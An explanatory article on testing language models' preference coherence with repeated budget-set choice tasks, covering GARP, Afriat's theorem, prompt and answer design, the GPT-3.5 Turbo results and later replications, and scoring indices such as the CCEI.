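# Measuring preference coherence in language models with repeated budget-set choice tasks

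## What a budget-set test asks of a language model

A budget-set test checks whether a series of choices could all come from one consistent set of preferences. Economists developed it to study consumers, and since 2023 researchers have also applied it to large language models. In a typical task, the model divides 100 points between two goods at stated prices. If meat costs 1 point per unit and tomatoes cost 2, the model might choose 60 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes, which uses all 100 points. The quantities it chooses are its *bundle*, and the *budget set* is all the bundles that 100 points can buy at those prices.

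Tastes differ, so no single answer can be wrong, but two answers can contradict each other. Suppose meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 2, and the model spends its 100 points on 20 meat and 40 tomatoes. Then the prices swap, and it spends 100 points on 40 meat and 20 tomatoes. At the first prices, the 40-meat bundle would have cost only 80 points, and the model could have spent the other 20 on more of both foods. If more food is better than less, choosing the 20-meat bundle instead means the model prefers it. At the second prices, the 20-meat bundle would also have cost only 80 points. By the same reasoning, the model prefers the 40-meat bundle, so no ranking of bundles fits both answers.

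### Revealed preference, GARP and Afriat's theorem

Economists say that a bundle x is *directly revealed preferred* to a bundle y if the subject chose x when y was affordable. These comparisons also link up into chains, and some contradictions only appear in a chain. Add bread as a third good and suppose the model buys 25 units each of two foods in every task:

| Prices (meat, tomatoes, bread) | The model chooses | Cost of meat and bread | Cost of meat and tomatoes | Cost of tomatoes and bread |
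|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | meat and bread | 100 | 75 | 125 |
| 3, 1, 2 | meat and tomatoes | 125 | 100 | 75 |
| 2, 3, 1 | tomatoes and bread | 75 | 125 | 100 |

Any two of these answers are compatible, because the model could not afford one of the two bundles when it chose the other. But all three together form a cycle, in which the model chose meat and bread over meat and tomatoes, meat and tomatoes over tomatoes and bread, and tomatoes and bread over meat and bread.

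The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out preference cycles of any length. If x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain of choices, then the subject must never have chosen y in a task where x was strictly cheaper. The axiom says "strictly" because two bundles that cost the same may be equally good. When a test has only two goods, checking longer chains finds no inconsistency in a subject's choices unless checking pairs of bundles also finds one. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains the same point about two closely related axioms.

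Afriat's theorem connects GARP to utility. A utility function gives every bundle a number, and it *rationalises* a set of choices if each chosen bundle has a number at least as high as every other bundle the subject could have afforded. The theorem, which goes back to Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, holds that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing, concave utility function rationalises it. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units are worth less and less.)

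One direction is easy. If a utility function lies behind the choices, then utility can never rise as one follows a chain of revealed preferences downwards, and a circle with one strict step would make some bundle better than itself. The other direction needs a construction, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out in full. For each task t, look for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the worth of one extra point in that task, such that for every pair of tasks

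uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of task t − cost of bundle t at those prices).

In the meat-and-tomato example, both cost differences are 80 − 100 = −20, so the two conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 20λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is false for any positive λ₁ and λ₂, so no utility function fits these choices. When suitable values of u and λ do exist, each task gives a linear formula for the value of any bundle, and the bundle's utility is the lowest of those values. A computer can find u and λ quickly by linear programming.

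The test must require utility to be increasing, because otherwise a constant function, indifferent between all bundles, would rationalise any data. Requiring continuity and concavity as well does not make the test stricter. Dziewulski and colleagues show that if any preference for a little more of something fits the data, a continuous and concave utility function fits them too. So a pass is no evidence that the subject's utility is concave, and many different functions will usually fit the same answers.

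The "if and only if" separates this test from a checklist of known biases, which a subject could pass while being inconsistent in some way nobody had listed. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that GARP leaves no such gap, because if the answers pass, some utility function produces every one of them, and no further test of the same data can reject the subject as non-maximising. The guarantee covers only those data, so a subject who passes on 25 tasks can fail once a 26th is added. It also covers only this standard of rationality. If the goods are payoffs in uncertain events, a subject can pass GARP and still fail the stricter conditions of expected utility theory, on which an agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

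### From shoppers to language models

Paul Samuelson began this work in 1938 by showing how to define rational choice from observable choices, without relying on a hidden quantity such as utility. His axiom compared bundles in pairs, and Hendrik Houthakker extended the comparisons to chains of bundles in 1950. Afriat supplied the test for a finite list of purchases. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test such data, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility.

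Household records are a weak test of consistency because everyday prices change too little for budget sets to cross. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) reviews experiments that addressed this problem. In 1973 Raymond Battalio and colleagues made large price changes in the commissary of a psychiatric hospital, and between 5 and 50 percent of the patients violated revealed preference, depending on how one treats errors in the records. However, tastes may change from week to week, which looks the same as inconsistency. Later experimenters therefore presented all the budget sets in one sitting and gave the subject what they had chosen from one of them, picked at random. Using this method, James Andreoni and John Miller found violations in 9 percent of 142 students who divided money between themselves and someone else over eight budgets. Reinhard Sippel used eight consumption goods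 and ten budgets and found violations in 24 of 42 subjects.

Harbaugh and colleagues tested children, with bags of chips and boxes of juice as the goods. The younger children struggled with the arithmetic of a budget, so each of the 11 tasks listed between three and seven ready-made bundles. Among the 7-year-olds, 26 percent had no violations, compared with 62 percent of the 11-year-olds and 65 percent of the undergraduates. The paper warns against reading these figures as the share of each age group that can choose rationally, since a child who passes this test might fail a harder one. Later data seem to support that caution. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analyses a 50-budget experiment, which gives subjects more chances to violate GARP, and only 20 of its 154 human subjects satisfy it.

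A budget-set test doesn't require subjects to explain their reasons, so economists could use it with children and, in looser form, with rats and pigeons. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now long-superseded language model that powered ChatGPT at the time. Its choices were more consistent than those of people given the same tasks.

### What changes when the subject is a language model

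A student doing budget tasks is one person who can remember earlier choices and has some interest in the goods, such as juice. A language model will never receive the goods, and its answer is a draw from a probability distribution. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Changing the prompt changes the distribution, even if the budget set stays the same.

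The sampling temperature also changes the distribution. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, the 2026 paper on simulated consumers, explains that a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out. Suppose, to simplify, that two complete answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 about 0.67 and 0.33.

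Temperature gives only limited control over how much a model's answers vary. Commercial models can vary even at temperature 0, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025). *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) drew 20 answers per question at each of several temperatures from 0 to 2 and found them highly stable throughout. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, changing the temperature has little effect. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, accept only a default temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano.

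What a pass on a budget-set test shows depends on whether the tasks share a chat. If they all run in one chat, the model can fit new answers to its previous ones. A pass then shows that a single conversation is consistent, which the model may achieve by copying its own pattern. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* included a memory condition that pasted the accumulated questions and answers into every new prompt. If each task opens a fresh context, only the model and the shared wording connect the answers, so a pass shows consistency in whatever the model brings to each task.

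Because answers vary, it helps to distinguish three terms. A *battery* is a set of budget tasks, for example 25, whose answers the experimenter scores together. A *run* is one complete administration of the battery to one model. A *replicate* is a repeated answer to the same budget task, given in a fresh context. Ten runs of a 25-task battery in fresh contexts thus produce 250 answers, ten replicates of each task. Replicates of one task may differ without violating GARP, because GARP allows a tie between two bundles that each use up the same budget. However, one replicate may be consistent with the answers to the other tasks while another violates GARP when combined with them.

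It is not obvious what should be coherent in a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a problem of translation, because classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budget sets, while a language model produces tokens in response to a prompt. Stating prices and a budget in the prompt supplies the budget sets but not the single agent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) proposes requiring only that a model's *expected* answers fit one utility function, so variation around the average does not count as incoherence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead treats the token probabilities as the output of a random utility model, in which each choice maximises a utility function drawn from a fixed distribution. On that view, the way a model works does not guarantee stable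 preferences, so researchers have to test the token probabilities for them.

### Coherence, good aims and inner preferences

A model may choose coherently and still have terrible preferences, if it has preferences at all. If the two goods are money for the model and money for a stranger, a model that keeps every point satisfies GARP, and so does one that gives every point away. Andrews states that the function behind a perfect score could be arbitrary, and he offers coherence checks as a complement to other evaluations. He cites 2025 work by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes show unappealing goals. The coherence finding is still disputed, because later stress tests found substantial inconsistency.

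A pass also doesn't show that the model has preferences in any inner sense. A one-line program that spends half the points on each good will pass any budget-set test, because its choices maximise a textbook utility function (the product of the two quantities), but nobody would say that the program likes either good. Chen and colleagues accordingly claim only that language models can act "as if" they were rational decision makers.

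People can also pass a budget-set test in a misleading way. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried economics faculty and graduate students as their adult comparison group. These subjects knew the theory and cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they liked, so most of them put everything on one good, which they knew would avoid violations. The experimenters switched to undergraduates who had not yet been taught revealed preference. A language model trained on economics textbooks is arguably closer to the faculty than to the undergraduates.

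### Do rational-choice tests suit language models at all?

Andrews notes that some authors reject the whole framework, citing Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticizes expected utility theory as a standard for people and machines. It does not discuss GARP, so it is not immediately clear which of its objections also apply to GARP.

The most serious objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concerns completeness, the assumption that an agent can rank any two options. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) test language models on this axiom in *Sparks of Rationality*, and a utility function over bundles also assumes it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a rational agent may have preference gaps, where neither of two options is better but they are not equally good either. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk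 of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. An agent with such gaps must still choose in a budget task. It may choose differently on different occasions, and so violate GARP without making a mistake by its own standards.

The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent agents lose money. A *money pump* is a sequence of trades that leaves an agent worse off even though it finds each trade acceptable. Andrews cites 2025 work by Alexandra Chadwick and colleagues that builds such sequences against language models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an agent with gaps in its preferences is safe if it never accepts something worse than an option it turned down earlier. This seems a good defence for an agent with a memory, but a model that meets every task in a fresh context can't use it because it has no record of what it turned down.

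Two further objections, both from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, are much weaker against a small budget-set test. The first is that almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, can be described as utility maximisation. That is true if utility may depend on anything, but many patterns of choice are ruled out once the goods are fixed and more of them must be better. In simulations by Harbaugh and colleagues, random choosers averaged almost nine GARP violations over 11 tasks. The second objection is that many utility functions are too hard to compute for any real agent to maximise them. This is hardly a concern with two goods and 100 points, though it could become one with many goods.

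The two sides are closer on context than Andrews's brief mention suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend AI systems that are coherent within a task or role and have no fixed ranking across roles. Andrews recommends giving the model one role per batch of tasks, such as a shopper buying groceries, and testing consistency only within that role, so a model could meet both standards.

It is still unclear where one context ends and the next begins. Andrews counts a violation against the model even when it arises only because the same budget set was worded differently. Someone who thinks preferences depend on context could reply that new wording sometimes creates a new context, as a move from groceries to pension savings surely does. That argument is much harder to make when the only change is that tomatoes are now listed before meat.

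## How to write the tasks and collect the answers

Before running a budget-set test, an experimenter has to choose the goods, prices and instructions, and decide how to handle nonsensical answers. The 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo by Chen and colleagues is a useful example because the paper's appendix prints the prompts. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods. The experimenters ran a set of 25 tasks 100 times at temperature 0 for each of four pairs of goods, which produced 10,000 answers. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample. More than 110 of them did the tasks in the same wording as the model, and the rest did reworded versions.

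### Choosing the goods

In the risk tasks, the model split its points between two assets, each with a 50 percent chance of being the one that paid out. The test assumes that more money is better than less, which is almost always true. The equal chances also allow an extra check. Suppose asset A costs more per dollar of payoff than asset B, and a subject buys more of A than of B. Swapping the two amounts would give the subject the same gamble with points left over, so buying more of A is a mistake whatever the subject's attitude to risk. Yet a subject who puts every point on A in every task satisfies GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a modified version of GARP that can detect this mistake. Investment tasks also suit a stricter test that Andrews proposes, which checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money explain all the answers. As of August 2026, he knew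 of no such test on a language model's choices.

The time tasks offered one payment today and another in a month. On average, people treated the two dates as nearly interchangeable, which favours putting everything on whichever date pays more, a rule that is easy to follow consistently. In the social tasks, people divided money between themselves and a stranger. For a language model, the "self" in these tasks is a character in the prompt, so its answer may be a prediction of what such a person would do.

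The food tasks used meat and tomatoes, which need little explanation, but one point bought between 0.1 and 1 kg, so 100 points could buy as much as 100 kg of ham. GARP assumes that more is better, but few shoppers would want that much. In one sample answer, the model bought 56 kg of meat and said that it keeps longer than tomatoes. Offering less food per point would avoid the problem.

People had a stake in most of these choices. Chen and colleagues picked one in 30 participants for a bonus and paid out one of that person's decisions, although the food choices stayed hypothetical and earned a flat $50. The model had no stake in any of its choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave choices a consequence by offering 20 models pairs of tasks and making each model carry out the one it chose. Their experiment had no prices or budgets, but one could build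 a budget-set test from similar goods by letting a model divide points between metaphors and crossword clues and then making it write them. However, more of a good would no longer be clearly better. Models tended to choose the shorter of two versions more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative.

### Why a third good matters

With two goods, testing GARP only requires checking pairs of answers, a result that Chen and colleagues trace to a 1958 paper by Rose. We can see why by trying to build a cycle of three bundles without a contradictory pair, leaving aside exact ties. In the cycle, the model chose x when it could afford y, y when it could afford z, and z when it could afford x. To avoid a contradictory pair, z must have been too expensive when the model chose x, x when it chose y, and y when it chose z.

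Each bundle is then cheaper than each of the others in some task, so none of them contains more of both foods than another. Suppose y is the middle bundle when they are ordered from most meat to most tomatoes (the argument is the same for the others). When the model chose z, it could afford x and z, and therefore any mixture of the two, but not y. So y must contain more of both foods than some mixture of x and z. When the model chose x, x used up the whole budget and z cost more, so all those mixtures were over budget. Since y contains more of both foods than one of those mixtures, y was over budget too, which contradicts the assumption that the model could afford y when it chose x.

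Passing a two-good battery is therefore no evidence that a model would avoid the longer cycles that become possible with a third good, as in the earlier example with meat, tomatoes and bread.

The third good makes the arithmetic harder, so a violation may come from a calculation error. It also gives each task two relative prices instead of one, so 25 tasks cover the possible prices more thinly. Andrews considers the two-good design and the limited number of budgets to be the main limitations of Chen and colleagues' test, and notes that language models can supply far more data than people.

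### How many budgets, and at what prices

Every new task adds a comparison with each earlier one. A battery of 25 tasks contains 300 pairs of answers and one of 50 contains 1,225, so longer batteries are harder to pass. About 61 percent of people passed Chen and colleagues' 25 risk tasks, compared with 13 percent in the 50-budget investment experiment that *GARP-EFM* analyses. The experiments differ in other ways too, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the number of tasks. Fatigue limits how many tasks people can do, but it does not limit a model. The median participant needed half an hour for 100 tasks.

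Chen and colleagues stated prices as returns, so that one point bought either M units of one good or N units of the other. They drew M and N at random between 0.1 and 1, to two decimals, with the larger at least 0.5. If M is 0.8, one unit of the first good costs 1/0.8 = 1.25 points.

When the model spends the full budget in two tasks, its answers can contradict each other only if the budget lines cross, which happens when one task has the better return on meat and the other has the better return on tomatoes. With uniform draws, requiring the larger return to be at least 0.5 raises the share of crossing pairs from 50 percent to about 59 percent, so roughly 180 of the 300 pairs can reveal an inconsistency.

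Chen and colleagues don't state whether all 100 runs used the same 25 pairs of prices. The runs seem to have used different prices, because in the appendix Chen and colleagues compare the model with simulated subjects who, like the model, chose from randomly generated budget sets. If so, each run was a different test, and some may have failed because their prices happened to be more demanding. Reusing one set of prices makes runs comparable but leaves other prices untested. An experimenter who can afford both could repeat one fixed set and add some runs with new prices.

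Round numbers can cause the usual score to miss a GARP violation. That score, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the answers satisfy GARP. Andrews points out that it can also equal 1 when GARP fails, if a bundle from one task costs exactly the full budget in another. Suppose meat and tomatoes both cost 1 point and the model buys 40 meat and 60 tomatoes. Then the prices change to 1.2 and 0.7, and it buys 60 meat and 40 tomatoes. The second bundle would have cost exactly 100 points at the first prices, while the first bundle would have cost only 90 at the second prices. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is still 1 because it measures how far budgets must shrink to remove the contradiction, and here even the smallest reduction is enough.

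Andrews proves that such cases have probability zero if the prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions, each answer depends only on its own task's prices and budget, and the model spends its whole budget. Prices with two decimals come close to meeting the first condition. Running several tasks in one chat can violate the second, because later answers may depend on earlier tasks.

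### The role and the instructions

Chen and colleagues' prompt had three parts. In the system message, which sets a model's general behaviour, they told GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a human decision maker, expect 25 rounds and choose the solutions it liked most. They also warned it that they would treat a missing answer as a random choice. They then described the task in the assistant role, which normally holds the model's own replies. Finally, they used the user role for comprehension questions and the tasks. In a food task, for example, they told the model how many kilograms of meat and of tomatoes one point would buy, and asked it to allocate its points between the two.

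They required an answer in every round to prevent the model from replying that, as an AI, it cannot make decisions. The drawback of the human role is that the test then measures how the model plays a person. Newer models may answer without such a role. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) assigned no persona in its main experiment, and three of its four models gave only valid answers.

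The evidence on whether roles affect consistency is mixed. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried 14 personas, varying traits such as age, education level and occupation, and found no significant change in any model's CCEI. Andrews cites 2025 work by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Personas can also change what a model chooses without changing its consistency. When Wang, Yao and colleagues tested models in economic games, personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 36 percent of comparisons.

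Comprehension questions help distinguish inconsistent preferences from a misread task. Chen and colleagues wrote three questions for each pair of goods, asked the model each one 25 times, and found no misunderstanding. In one food question, the model had to work out what it would receive if it spent 90 points on meat at 0.8 kg per point and 10 points on tomatoes at 0.2 kg per point. The correct answer is 72 kg of meat and 2 kg of tomatoes.

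Correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the model uses the stated prices when it chooses. Another question with the same prices asked the model to choose an allocation and explain it. In the sample answer, the model put 70 points on meat, partly because meat "is more expensive". But a kilogram of meat cost 1.25 points and a kilogram of tomatoes cost 5, so the model seems to have relied on typical shop prices instead. A direct question about which good is cheaper would be worth adding.

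Worked examples can also influence the answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that including an example affected consistency in the social tasks but not in the risk tasks. They also told the models that one randomly selected round would determine their payment, as experimenters usually tell people. The payment is hypothetical for a model, and removing the instruction made no substantial difference.

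### Answer format, unspent points and rounding

Chen and colleagues asked for the number of points to spend on each good and calculated the quantities from the answers. The two numbers must add up to 100, so it is easy to check that the model has used its budget. If the model has to state quantities, it must also do the division, and its rounding will often leave a few points unspent or push it over budget. Listing ready-made bundles removes the arithmetic, but it lowered scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo and some later small models. Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend open-ended answers where possible. They asked for these in JSON, a standard format for labelled data that software can read directly.

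The experimenter needs a rule for answers that leave points unspent. Suppose a model spends only 60 of its 100 points in every task. Revealed-preference calculations often treat the points spent as the budget, so the model could still get a perfect score. If the experimenter uses the stated budget of 100, each answer contradicts the assumption that more is better, since the model could have bought more of both goods. Wang, Yao and colleagues classify answers that don't add up to 100 as invalid. Rescaling them to 100 would save data, but the experimenter would be guessing how the model would have spent the remaining points.

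Goods sold only in whole units can make a sensible subject violate GARP. Suppose someone values a tin of meat and a tin of tomatoes equally and has 3 points. When meat costs 3 and tomatoes cost 2, they can afford one tin of either and take the meat. When the prices swap, they take the tomatoes. Each time they passed up a cheaper tin, so the two choices together violate GARP, but neither choice was a mistake because the leftover point couldn't buy anything. Dziewulski and colleagues report, from work by Polisson and Quah, that a utility maximiser can't fail in this way if at least one good is divisible, which is a reason to sell food by weight.

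Rounding the points has a smaller effect. Suppose a subject wants equal weights of meat and tomatoes, and one point buys 0.6 kg of meat or 0.5 kg of tomatoes. The ideal is to spend about 45.45 of the 100 points on meat. Rounded to 45, this gives 27 kg of meat and 27.5 kg of tomatoes. If the returns swap, the subject spends 55 points on meat and gets 27.5 kg of meat and 27 kg of tomatoes. In each task, the bundle chosen in the other task would have taken only 99.83 points, so the answers violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.998. A run can therefore fail the strict test because of rounding alone. Allowing decimals or using a budget of 1,000 points would reduce the error.

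Scoring should use the prices displayed in the prompt, including any rounding. If a prompt shows a price of 1.11 points and the scoring program uses 1/0.9, the program checks a slightly different budget set from the one in the prompt.

### Refusals and other invalid answers

An invalid answer may be a refusal, a reply that the program can't read, or an allocation that breaks the rules. These should be counted separately, because a refusal contains no choice, while an unreadable reply may contain one. For example, if a model writes "60 points on meat and the rest on tomatoes" instead of JSON, a program that accepts more formats could recover its choice.

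Chen and colleagues left refusals out, even though their prompt warned about random choices. Invalid responses made up 4.7 percent of the total at temperature 0.5 and 9.8 percent at temperature 1. The study found similar consistency at all temperatures, but it compared only valid answers, so it can't show that temperature had no effect on the model as a whole.

Dropping individual invalid answers makes a battery easier to pass. Removing an answer can only reduce the number of contradictions, and a 25-task run with 20 answers left has 190 pairs of answers to compare instead of 300. Dropping every incomplete run avoids this but can discard most of the data. If each answer independently had a 9.8 percent chance of being invalid, only about 8 percent of 25-task runs would be complete. The remaining runs may also be unusually consistent, if whatever makes a model give invalid answers also makes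 it choose inconsistently.

Wang, Yao and colleagues excluded invalid answers and continued until each run had 25 valid ones. This keeps the battery at full length, but the score still describes only the model's valid answers. If a model tends to give invalid answers when one good is much cheaper than the other, drawing new prices after each invalid answer will gradually replace the hard tasks with easy ones. Repeating the same budget set avoids that.

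Researchers can also report how much the missing answers could change the pass rate. Suppose 90 of 100 runs are complete and 81 of those pass. Dropping the incomplete runs gives a pass rate of 90 percent. Counting them all as failures gives 81 percent, and counting them all as passes gives 91 percent. Readers can only make this calculation if they know how many answers were invalid. Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed 12 published language-model experiments and found that only four reported the share of invalid answers.

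### What GPT-3.5 Turbo did

In the main condition, most of the model's runs had no violations:

| Goods | Model's runs that passed, out of 100 | People who passed | Model's mean CCEI | People's mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 95 | 60.9% | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Payments today and in a month | 89 | 79.1% | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Payments to self and a stranger | 81 | 52.2% | 0.997 | 0.967 |
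| Meat and tomatoes | 92 | 43.5% | 0.999 | 0.963 |

The pass rates for people are those in Chen and colleagues' appendix plus 0.1 percentage points, because the appendix subtracts the pass rate of simulated random choosers. People and the model look closer on average scores than on pass rates, because most people's violations were small. With meat and tomatoes, the average scores differ by less than 0.04, but the model passed about twice as often as people did. People had no money at stake in the food tasks, which may have made them less careful.

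Chen and colleagues then checked whether the model responded to prices at all, since a subject can pass by putting everything on one good. It did, and more regularly than people: it almost always bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. They also fitted a standard utility function with two parameters. The weight α shows how much the subject favours one good, and ρ shows how readily it switches to the cheaper one. According to this function, the share of points that goes to good 1 is

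g / ((p₁/p₂)^r + g), where r = ρ/(1 − ρ) and g = (α/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − ρ)).

For the model, α was between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52 for all four pairs of goods. If both parameters are exactly 0.5, then r and g both equal 1, and the formula becomes p₂/(p₁ + p₂). Since prices are 1/M and 1/N, this equals M/(M + N), so the subject divides its points in proportion to the two returns in the prompt. Returns of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to 80 and 20 points, which is what the model chose in its sample answer for the social tasks.

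So the model may have applied one simple numerical rule, whether it was buying ham or giving money to a stranger, with little regard to the difference. That rule maximises a utility function, so it passes GARP, and the high scores are genuine. But they would then be weak evidence of four separate sets of preferences. The estimates for people varied much more between the pairs of goods, with ρ ranging from 0.33 to 0.98. The model's figures are averages over many runs, so they don't show that it followed the rule in any particular task.

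### Later models

Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the risk and social tasks in 2025 with 100 runs per model, and compared the results with the same human data:

| Subject | Mean CCEI, risk | Mean CCEI, social |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
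| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |

High scores were therefore not limited to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Llama, a small model, was less consistent than people in the risk tasks. The study is closely related to the original, since Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong co-wrote both papers. It changed the prompt, the answer format and the temperature, which may explain small differences between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later models. In both domains, each new task came with the preceding dialogue, so the scores measure consistency within one conversation.

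Of the four newer models, only DeepSeek-V3-0324 dates from 2025, and its developer has since replaced it. There seems to be no published replication on a model released in 2026, although one may exist outside the preprint literature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the type of choice, so older scores are a poor guide to current models.

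Tests without budget sets offer some indirect evidence. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that reasoning models comply with axioms of rational choice more than models that answer without reasoning first. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models. Current leading models are unlikely to do much worse than GPT-4o on the original two-good battery, and the battery could hardly show that they do better because scores are already so close to 1.

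## How to score the answers

A program checks whether the answers satisfy GARP and, if they don't, measures how badly they fail. The check is exact and takes a fraction of a second. Measuring the failure is more contentious because economists use several indices, which can rank the same subjects differently.

### Checking GARP

The program needs only the prices and the chosen bundles:

1. Work out what every chosen bundle would have cost in every task. With 25 tasks, this gives a table of 625 costs.
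2. For each pair of tasks t and s, mark "t over s" if bundle s would have cost no more than bundle t at the prices of task t. These marks are the direct comparisons.
3. Add the chains. If there is a mark for t over k and another for k over s, mark t over s as well. The standard method, Warshall's algorithm, tries each task in turn as the middle link k, which takes 25³ = 15,625 steps. The result is the *transitive closure* of the direct comparisons.
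4. Look for a strict reversal. For every mark "t over s", check whether bundle t would have cost strictly less than bundle s at the prices of task s. If it would, the answers violate GARP.

In the earlier example with three foods, a program without step 3 would pass the model's answers despite the reversal in them. Step 2 marks meat and bread over meat and tomatoes, and meat and tomatoes over tomatoes and bread. From these two results, step 3 marks meat and bread over tomatoes and bread. Step 4 then finds the reversal, because meat and bread would have cost only 75 of the 100 points when the model chose tomatoes and bread.

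Computers store most decimals inexactly, so a cost of 100 points may come out as 99.99999999999999. Step 4 would then count a tie as a violation. Using exact fractions avoids this, as does treating costs as equal if they differ by less than, say, a billionth of a point.

### Finding the CCEI

Answers fail GARP whether the violation comes from a tiny rounding error or a gross contradiction. The CCEI distinguishes the two by scaling down the budgets. At a scaling factor e, bundle t counts as revealed preferred to bundle s only if s would have cost at most e times as much as t. Lowering e removes comparisons, so it can remove contradictions but never create them. The CCEI is the threshold value of e between passing and failing GARP.

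Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two tasks, shown here with meat and tomatoes as the goods and a budget of 1 point:

| Task | Prices (meat, tomatoes) | Chosen bundle | Cost of the mixed bundle | Cost of the all-meat bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1 | mixed: 0.4 meat, 0.8 tomatoes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | all-meat: 1 meat, 0 tomatoes | 0.8 | 1 |

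The subject buys mostly tomatoes when tomatoes are expensive and only meat when meat is expensive. Each time, the other bundle is cheaper, so the answers violate GARP.

A binary search finds the CCEI by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Here e = 1 fails and e = 0.5 passes, so the program tries 0.75, which passes. It then tries 0.875 and 0.8125, which both fail, and eventually converges on 0.8. Twenty halvings locate the CCEI to within a millionth.

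The CCEI in this example is 0.8 because the contradiction needs both comparisons. The choice in task 1 still counts as a comparison when e is as low as 0.5, but the choice in task 2 stops counting once e falls below 0.8, which removes the contradiction. Any cycle breaks once e falls below the highest cost ratio among its comparisons. If the answers contain several cycles, the CCEI is the value of e at which the last of them breaks.

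The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the answers pass. Many papers define it as the largest such value, but a largest value may not exist. Here, the answers pass at every value below 0.8 but fail at exactly 0.8, because the mixed bundle still just fits the scaled budget in task 2.

A program can also find the CCEI exactly. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) shows that the CCEI always equals one of the cost ratios from step 1, such as 0.8/1 in the example. It is the largest ratio, up to 1, at which no cycle consists entirely of strict comparisons. A battery of 25 tasks has at most 601 candidate values, so a binary search through the sorted list needs about ten checks.

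### Three other indices

The *Houtman-Maks index* is the largest share of the answers that together satisfy GARP. In Echenique's two-answer example, either answer satisfies GARP on its own, but the two together don't, so the index is 0.5. Some papers instead report the number of answers that must be removed to satisfy GARP.

The *money pump index* measures how much a trader could earn from the contradiction. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced the index, applied it to household food purchases, and found many violations, most of them small. In the two-task example, the trader buys the mixed bundle at task 2 prices for 0.8 points and the all-meat bundle at task 1 prices for 0.5, then sells them to the subject for 1 point each. The trader makes 2 − 1.3 = 0.7 points, and dividing by the 2 points the subject spent gives an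 index of 0.35. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) connects the money a trader can extract with how far the subject falls short of maximising utility.

*Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) defines the *minimum cost index* as the lowest total cost of ignoring enough comparisons to break every cycle, divided by total spending. The cost of ignoring a comparison is the number of points the subject would have saved by taking the other bundle, which is 0.5 for the choice in task 1 and 0.2 for the choice in task 2. Ignoring either comparison breaks the cycle, so the index is the smaller cost, 0.2, divided by total spending of 2, or 0.10.

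The differences become clearer in a longer battery. Suppose the same two answers come from a battery of 25 tasks with equal budgets, and the other 23 answers create no further contradictions:

| Index | Best score | The two tasks alone | The same two answers among 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Houtman-Maks (share kept) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Money pump (mean over contradictions) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
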